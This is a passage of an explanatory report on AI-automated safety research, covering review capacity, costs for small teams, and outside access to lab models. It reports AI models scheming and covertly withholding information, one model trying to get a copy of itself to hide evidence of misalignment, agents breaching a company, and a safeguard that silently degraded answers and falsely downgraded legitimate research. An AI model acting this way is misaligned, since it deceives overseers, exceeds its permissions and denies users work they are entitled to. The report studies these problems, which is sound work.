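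Rules on AI use mostly concern disclosure and responsibility. ICLR 2026 required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for the content. arXiv does not allow authors to list an AI tool as a co-author. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting survey articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, because it was receiving too many. This did not affect ordinary reports of experiments.

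In its 2025 policy, LessWrong asked people who write with AI to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, and to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand. A 3,000-word post would therefore take at least an hour. That adds little time to an experiment that took a week, but it would limit someone who wants to post ten results a day.

None of these rules ensures that anyone runs the code. If a researcher discloses that an agent wrote her sorting program, a reviewer knows where an error might be but still needs the program, the logs and enough time to find it.

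### How the August paper changed

The August study shows how a result published before peer review can change. Chen, Wen and Kirchner first published the full report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. The later paper revised the text and dropped "Reliably" from the title. It also added "Well-characterized" to the title, which limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

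| Subject | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| What the human researchers did | "develop methods" | "develop one-shot methods" |
| Effect of the reported methods on general capability | "preserves" | "largely preserves" |
| What decides whether a fix works | "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" | "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment" |

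Readers can now learn from "one-shot" in the abstract that the researchers had no chance to improve their ideas. In the first version, this was only in the body. The change in the last row matters too, because the people who choose and validate the benchmarks can misjudge them.

Anthropic's summary and the paper differ most on efficiency. The summary says Claude Sonnet 5's training data was 15,000 times more efficient. If that refers to the number of examples, Anthropic's production procedure uses about 36 million, which outsiders cannot check. Both versions of the paper instead compare Sonnet's 2,400 examples with published procedures, one of which used about 300,000 preference pairs (about 125 times as many) and another more than 1.4 million human comparisons (about 580 times as many). The later version's introduction warns that the finding covers only the ten failures and does not directly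 apply to alignment as a whole.

The revision was incomplete. The later version still says in its conclusion that the methods preserved general capabilities, and in its results that the agents "reliably" improved their scores. A careful reader could have spotted the overstatement in the first version, because its appendix already reported the losses in instruction following and a 10-point drop on a mathematics test with the method for reward hacking.

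Chen and colleagues give no reason for the changes in the main text of the later version. They may have responded to critics or reread their own work. They corrected their description of the findings, and the main results stayed the same. Someone who had read only Anthropic's summary would not have seen the corrections.

### Publishing before the checks are finished

Publishing early lets more people look for errors. Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks, so another group can rerun an experiment without waiting for a conference. Kirgis and colleagues invited other specialists to judge the agents' papers. If they had waited for a conference's decision, critics would have started months later, after developers had released newer models.

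The case for waiting is that people may act on a wrong result before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues fear that such a result may enter a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and that the company may deploy the system before the error is found. If outsiders take ten weeks to find a flaw and the company decides after four, publishing the result leads to a correction six weeks too late.

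This is a reason to delay the deployment decision, but not the publication. If the company keeps the result in an internal memo, it can still act on the result after four weeks, and outsiders will never find the flaw. If it publishes the result and waits for outside checks before relying on it, it gets early criticism and avoids acting on an unchecked claim. Waiting puts a company at a disadvantage when competitors are about to release their own models, so it may be tempted to publish early without delaying the deployment decision.

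Some results cannot be made public, such as those that explain how to get dangerous instructions out of a model. A company can instead give outside reviewers confidential access, as Anthropic did when METR assessed its rate of progress. The value of such a review depends on how much the company lets the reviewers see and publish.

### What the remedies catch and what they cost

If researchers freeze their plan before they see the results, they can't choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Writing the plan takes a person a few hours or an agent a few minutes. The mini-papers in the August study served this purpose, but a frozen plan can still be dishonest or badly designed. A plan for the training method also doesn't stop an agent from resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, so the plan must also limit how many times the team can take the test.

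AI reviewers are cheap to run and can read all the code, which human reviewers rarely do. But adding more of them helps less than it seems because, as Bowkis and colleagues warn, they can share flaws. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 30 of 100 errors. If a second reviewer misses the same share independently, only nine errors get past both. But if 20 of the 100 are errors that no copy of the model can recognise, about 21 get past two copies, and 20 get past ten. A model from another company may have different blind spots, though probably with some overlap. Human reviewers' mistakes aren't independent either, because researchers also share biases.

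AI reviewers may be most useful for finding faults that a person can then confirm quickly. If people treat a report of no faults as approval, AI review has replaced human review, as it partly did at the software company.

Independent replication catches more kinds of error, because another team may choose a different dataset, write new code and define a lie differently. It also takes more time and compute, especially if the other team has to repeat a week-long search on a large model. If the results differ, the team has to work out whether the difference exposes an error or comes from its own choices. It therefore makes sense to replicate the few results that later work will depend on, before that work begins.

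Staged review applies the same reasoning to people's time. Suppose a quick check takes a quarter as long as a full review, and the team from the backlog example reviews *x* of its four weekly results in full. The workload matches its capacity when

x + (4 − x)/4 = 2.5

which gives *x* = 2. The team can review two results in full and check two quickly each week, so the backlog stops growing. The quick check might cover only the raw replies, the number of attempts and the result on a held-out test.

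It is hard to choose which results should get a full review, because the stakes depend on how people use them. A finding about a small model may look unimportant in March but support a decision to release a much larger model in September. A team therefore needs to review a result again when its use changes. One simple rule would be to require a full review before anyone cites a result in a safety case. This would catch fewer errors than reviewing everything, because researchers may already have built other experiments on the result, but it would ensure the most careful check happens before the use where an error could do the most harm.

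### Measuring whether oversight keeps pace

An organisation that adopts these remedies still needs to know whether they are enough. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects progress and oversight. It defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight the research needs and what it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check or by leaving people with less detailed knowledge of the code. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave extensive logs and may free researchers to spend more time reviewing.

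One measure directly tests the reviewers: a company instructs an AI system to sabotage an experiment or manipulate an evaluation in a copy of its working environment, then counts how often its checks catch the attempt. This shows what the company can detect, but not how often its systems would attempt this unprompted. A companion measure counts real incidents, but misses any that go undetected.

Companies could also use software to track how researchers divide their time, including how much they spend reviewing AI-generated work. Time is an imperfect measure, since an hour of tired skimming counts the same as an hour of careful reading. Companies could record both how much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, and which actions AI systems may take without human approval. Chan and colleagues consider these three measures the easiest for companies to start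 with.

The most direct measure, which also takes the most effort, is to compare defect rates between levels of review. For a random sample of AI-generated code changes and analyses, a company would record what review each one received, what defects it had and when someone found them. It might find defects in ten of 100 fully reviewed results and in only four of 100 that had a quick check. The quick check may be adequate, the team may have used it only for easy cases, or more defects may have gone unnoticed. Auditing a sample from both groups equally thoroughly would test the last explanation.

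Chan and colleagues expect companies to find some of these figures embarrassing or commercially sensitive, so they suggest reporting confidentially to governments and combining figures into totals for the whole industry. They also note that experts may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and that some defects are discovered only long after publication.

Auditing a sample takes time away from ordinary reviews. Suppose the team with four results a week audits one at random each month. If all 12 audits in a year find nothing wrong, the true defect rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, because a team with that rate would get 12 clean audits about 5 per cent of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). To rule out a rate above 3 per cent with the same confidence, the team would need about 100 clean audits. That would take more than eight years at one audit a month, so a small team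 would have to pool its audits with those of other teams.

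## Small teams compared with large labs

A small team, such as two researchers at a nonprofit or a doctoral student and her supervisor, can rent much the same coding agents as the companies that train the leading AI models, but not most of the other resources those companies use in safety research. How much AI tools help a small team therefore depends heavily on its research question.

### What each side has to work with

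| Input | Small team | Large lab | What AI tools change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research labour | A few people and the agents they can pay for | Many people and large numbers of agents | Coding and running experiments become much cheaper, judgement less so |
| Computing power | A few rented processors | Large data centres, which safety staff share with product and capabilities teams | Agents use more of it and do not make it cheaper |
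| Models | Public models and open weights | The same, plus unreleased models | Nothing |
| Deployment data | Public datasets and the team's own records | Records of how customers and staff use its models | The data are faster to search but no easier to get |
| Review | A few colleagues and willing outsiders | More colleagues, who are also busy | AI reviewers find some errors, but people still have to confirm them |

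Researchers have different degrees of access to models. Most evaluations need only an API, which lets a program send prompts to a model and receive its replies. Some developers also offer fine-tuning, which lets customers train a closed model on their own examples without seeing its weights. If the weights are public, researchers can train the model in any way, look inside it and keep an identical copy for years, although the best open models are usually weaker than the best closed ones. Only the developer has the checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Researchers need these to find out when a model started to deceive, because testing the finished model can show only that it does.

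### The price of one search

The August study by Chen and colleagues gives enough figures to price a search. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour cost $960 in model fees. If each agent kept one H200 processor for the whole period, the search would also use 240 processor-hours. With *h* processor-hours at a rental price of *p* dollars, the cost is

960 + *hp*

Rental prices vary by provider and contract, but at an assumed $3 an hour, 240 hours would cost $720 and the whole search would cost $1,680. If the team paid only for the roughly 75 hours that 150 methods spend in training, the whole search would cost $1,185.

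This leaves out the literature survey, the code checks, the search for cheating and the Petri tests. Scoring also takes processor time, and some benchmarks use an AI judge with a fee for each reply. Anthropic's April study cost $22 per agent-hour, including computing. At that rate, 240 agent-hours would cost $5,280, though the study used a different model and task.

Staff time is likely to cost more than the search itself. If one researcher spends two weeks checking benchmarks, setting up the system and reading the results, her 80 hours cost $12,000 at the study's rate of $150 an hour, about seven times the cost of the $1,680 search. Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, so another team studying the same failures can avoid some of that work.

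Costs rise quickly with the size of the model. In the runs on larger open models, 12 agents worked for a week, each with eight processors. At the same assumed prices, a run costs about $48,000 for processors and $8,000 for agents. A small nonprofit could occasionally pay for such a run with a grant. It could not have repeated the trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic has not released that checkpoint.

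### Emergent misalignment

One of the best-known recent findings in AI safety came from outside the large labs. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and seven colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and did not tell the user. The trained model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

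The controls made the result convincing. A model trained on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did one trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore could not explain the change, which seemed to depend on the assistant harming an unsuspecting user. The team also found the effect in open models, including one with 32 billion parameters.

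The authors worked at the nonprofit Truthful AI, several universities, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, but none worked at OpenAI. They needed a surprising question, a few thousand examples and a way to train a capable model. A coding agent could now write the programs for such an experiment quickly, so choosing the question and designing the controls would take a larger share of the effort.

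The team could change GPT-4o's behaviour through the fine-tuning service but could not look inside the model to see what had changed. OpenAI later looked inside the model. Other researchers reproduced the effect in much smaller open models, so outsiders could study the mechanism there, though not in GPT-4o itself.

### Questions that need a lab's access

OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, on a problem that outsiders could not have handled alone. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, and then trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3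 per cent for o4-mini.

Both models were already public, so outsiders could have run similar tests on them, but only OpenAI could retrain them in this way. The study also relied on reading the models' reasoning, because the models might have become better at recognising tests, which OpenAI acknowledges may have affected the results. A small team can try the same training on an open model, but has to guess whether the result would carry over to o3.

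Access becomes more important as models get better at avoiding detection. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI disclosed internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR warned that if later models showed much less misbehavior, they might have learned to evade the monitoring. A final test before release can't rule this out. Evaluators would need to see how the company trained the model and what its monitors recorded along the way.

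Even with access, a small team may not have time to read what it receives. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three researchers from METR and another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

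The agents let three people cover far more records than they could have read in six days. But the investigators had to decide which of the agents' claims to check, and the short visit limited how many they could check.

### Whether the gap narrows

AI tools may help small teams catch up with large labs by supplying engineering labour. This used to be one of a large lab's main advantages, and a team of two can now buy a great deal of it. Skye and Eam used one agent and one processor to repair a 12-billion-parameter model in 12 hours. Many safety questions also need less computing power than training a leading model does, and small teams are free to study whatever they like, including failures that a company would rather not publicise. They lose some of the benefit of this freedom if they let agents pick the questions, since agents with similar instructions tend to choose similar topics.

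Large labs have the same tools as small teams and often get better ones first. They can run thousands of agents, and their agents can work with internal code and unreleased models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected when Anthropic limited what others could do with one of its models. He argued that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power.

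Greenblatt's rough formula for the pace of AI research shows how these arguments interact. It implies that a lab's advantage is

(ratio of labour)^0.55 × (ratio of computing power)^0.45

Suppose a lab puts ten times as much labour and 100 times as much computing power into a problem as a small team does. The lab then advances about 28 times as fast. If AI doubles the effective labour of both, the ratio is still 28. If the lab's better models triple its effective labour while the small team's only doubles, the ratio rises to 35. If the small team could buy enough agents to match the lab's labour, the ratio would fall to 8, and the remaining gap would come entirely from computing power. The formula describes AI research in general, so it probably gives computing power too much weight for safety research that uses little of it.

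A small team's speed relative to a large lab's matters most when both are racing to the same result. For many safety questions, though, someone only needs to find the answer in time. If AI agents cut a small team's project from a year to four months, the team may finish before the model it studied is obsolete. The result would be valuable even if a lab could have done the work in a week, especially if no lab was going to do it.

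Published work gives little direct evidence of whether the gap between small teams and large labs is growing or shrinking, partly because researchers from different kinds of organisation write papers together. Chen and colleagues come from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley, so a count by type of organisation could credit their study to a company or a university. METR's record is easier to interpret. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six reports on the autonomous abilities of models between April 2025 and September 2026. METR worked with the developer on all but one, which covered DeepSeek and Qwen, two open-weight model families.

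Outsiders can have a lot of influence on labs without such access. Companies also use evaluation tools built on the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, and Chen and colleagues chose their problems partly in response to a warning from researchers at the same institute. These examples are too few to show whether outside influence is becoming more common.

### Safeguards that block safety experiments

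Small teams depend on models that other organisations can restrict. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard to stop it from helping others develop leading language models. When the safeguard detected such a request, the model gave a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a 319-page document about the model and estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03 per cent of traffic.

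That share could still include a large part of AI researchers' requests. If one request in a thousand came from AI research, 0.03 per cent of all traffic could be up to 30 per cent of those requests. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, argues that much technical safety work, such as looking inside models or training them to behave better, is close to the work Anthropic wanted to limit. The writer asked friends in the field whether their projects would trigger the safeguard. Almost none could tell, and they were reluctant to use the model.

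A hidden safeguard can also ruin an experiment. Suppose a researcher tests how well Fable 5 can design training methods for honest models. If the model does badly, she can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the safeguard weakened its answers. Researchers already worry that a misaligned model might underperform on purpose, and in this case the developer deliberately made the model underperform.

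Anthropic apologised within two days and made the safeguard visible. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that users who ask for help training language models are now openly moved to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so researchers can at least discard the affected runs. But the change also brought more false alarms. One commenter on the LessWrong post triggered the downgrade by asking Fable to check the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and another researcher did so by asking about a paper from 2012.

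Such filters can also affect what researchers study. Skye and Eam left biological and medical questions out of both their search set and their final test to avoid triggering safeguards, so they never tested their repaired model on one of the most dangerous kinds of request.

Governments can cut off access too. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5 for everyone. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that two weeks later, Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 to some trusted US organisations but had not yet restored Fable 5. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at first. A team halfway through a study of Fable 5 would have had to stop, but could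 have carried on if it had been using an open-weight model.

### Credits, trusted access and fellowships

Several arrangements give outside researchers more than ordinary customers get. The simplest is free API credit. A $1,000 grant would cover the API fees for the agents in one search like those in the August study, but not the cost of processors or staff. Credit reduces what researchers pay to use a model but leaves its safeguards in place, and the company can choose whose work to support.

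Trusted-access programmes remove some safeguards for approved users. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 is available only through programmes designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wants similar access for AI researchers. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, he says Anthropic should have given academics and nonprofit staff a version without the safeguards from the start, though he accepts that the company would need to know who these users are. He also argues that science depends on independent people evaluating one another's ideas, which cannot happen if only the labs have the best tools.

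Fellowships give individual researchers funding, mentors and sometimes access to a company's internal resources. The August study's lead author was in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Most of the study used small open models that anyone can download, but the trial with the Opus 4.8 checkpoint depended on access from the company. Fellowships are a good way for newcomers to work on questions that need such access. They do less to make research independent, because a fellow who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to embarrass it, and the company controls the material others would need to repeat the work.

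### Outside testers and government institutes

Developers also give selected organisations access to models before release. OpenAI has given testers early checkpoints and models with fewer safeguards, which avoids the problem Skye and Eam had. Testers usually have little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists about one week for METR's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days to test two versions of GPT-5.5.

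Coding agents are especially useful in such a short period. A team could fit three 48-hour searches into a week if it had written its tests beforehand. But it would have almost no time left to investigate a strange result, which is often where a person's judgement matters most.

Government institutes do not depend on AI companies for money, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested many models before release. But its access depends on developers and, as became clear in September 2026, on the US government. Anthropic did not give the institute early access to Mythos 5.1. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share three new models, including Claude Opus 5.5, with the institute until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* attributes this to Politico, and neither company had confirmed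 it. METR, a US nonprofit, published an evaluation of Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic on the day the model was released. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost all access.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

The closest arrangement is for outside evaluators to work inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

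| Organisation | What it will study | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which employees it can speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
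| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, detailed the terms of its access to OpenAI's models in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. The staff can read the models' unedited reasoning, many transcripts from training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access.

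Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and workspace. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce can reveal publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether the refusals affected its conclusions. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms make it harder to hide a restriction, although readers still won't see the withheld evidence. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

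Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Before publishing anything it learns from an employee, Apollo must confirm it independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to provide a statement, Apollo can disclose that. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements but calls them far weaker than what Altman promised, because none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. It also says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

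The assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in the report that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Without Slack, an assessor may never learn that an employee noticed a problem, and so won't know to ask about it. OpenAI replied that this type of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

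These pilots give a few small organisations material that no coding agent could have produced. They do little for the rest of the field, because other researchers can't repeat an experiment on a model or transcripts that only the assessors have seen.

### Earlier access for safety researchers

The forecaster who expects capabilities research to speed up before safety research has proposed giving safety researchers a head start. For example, a company could use a new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. The forecaster also wants companies to commit a fixed share of their computing power to automated safety research.

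Suppose the new model makes researchers *g* times as productive as the previous one did. During a one-month head start, safety researchers do *g* months' work at the old pace while capabilities researchers do one, so a rough estimate of the gain for safety is *g* − 1 months of work. If *g* is 1.5, safety gains half a month per model, or about two months a year with four such models. If each model improves productivity by only 10 per cent, the annual gain is about 12 days.

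The policy would be hard to enforce because the boundary between the two kinds of research is unclear. A better way to train honest models, for example, may also make them more useful and so count as capabilities research. Safety researchers would also be relying on the new model when people knew least about its faults, so they would have to check its work especially carefully. A company may be unwilling to wait a month to use its best tool if its competitors don't do the same.

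In its simplest form, the proposal would help only the company's own safety staff. Small teams would benefit only if the company gave them access to the model during the same month, with enough computing power to use it and permission to publish their findings. The company would also have to let them use the model without safeguards that misclassify their experiments as a competitor's work.
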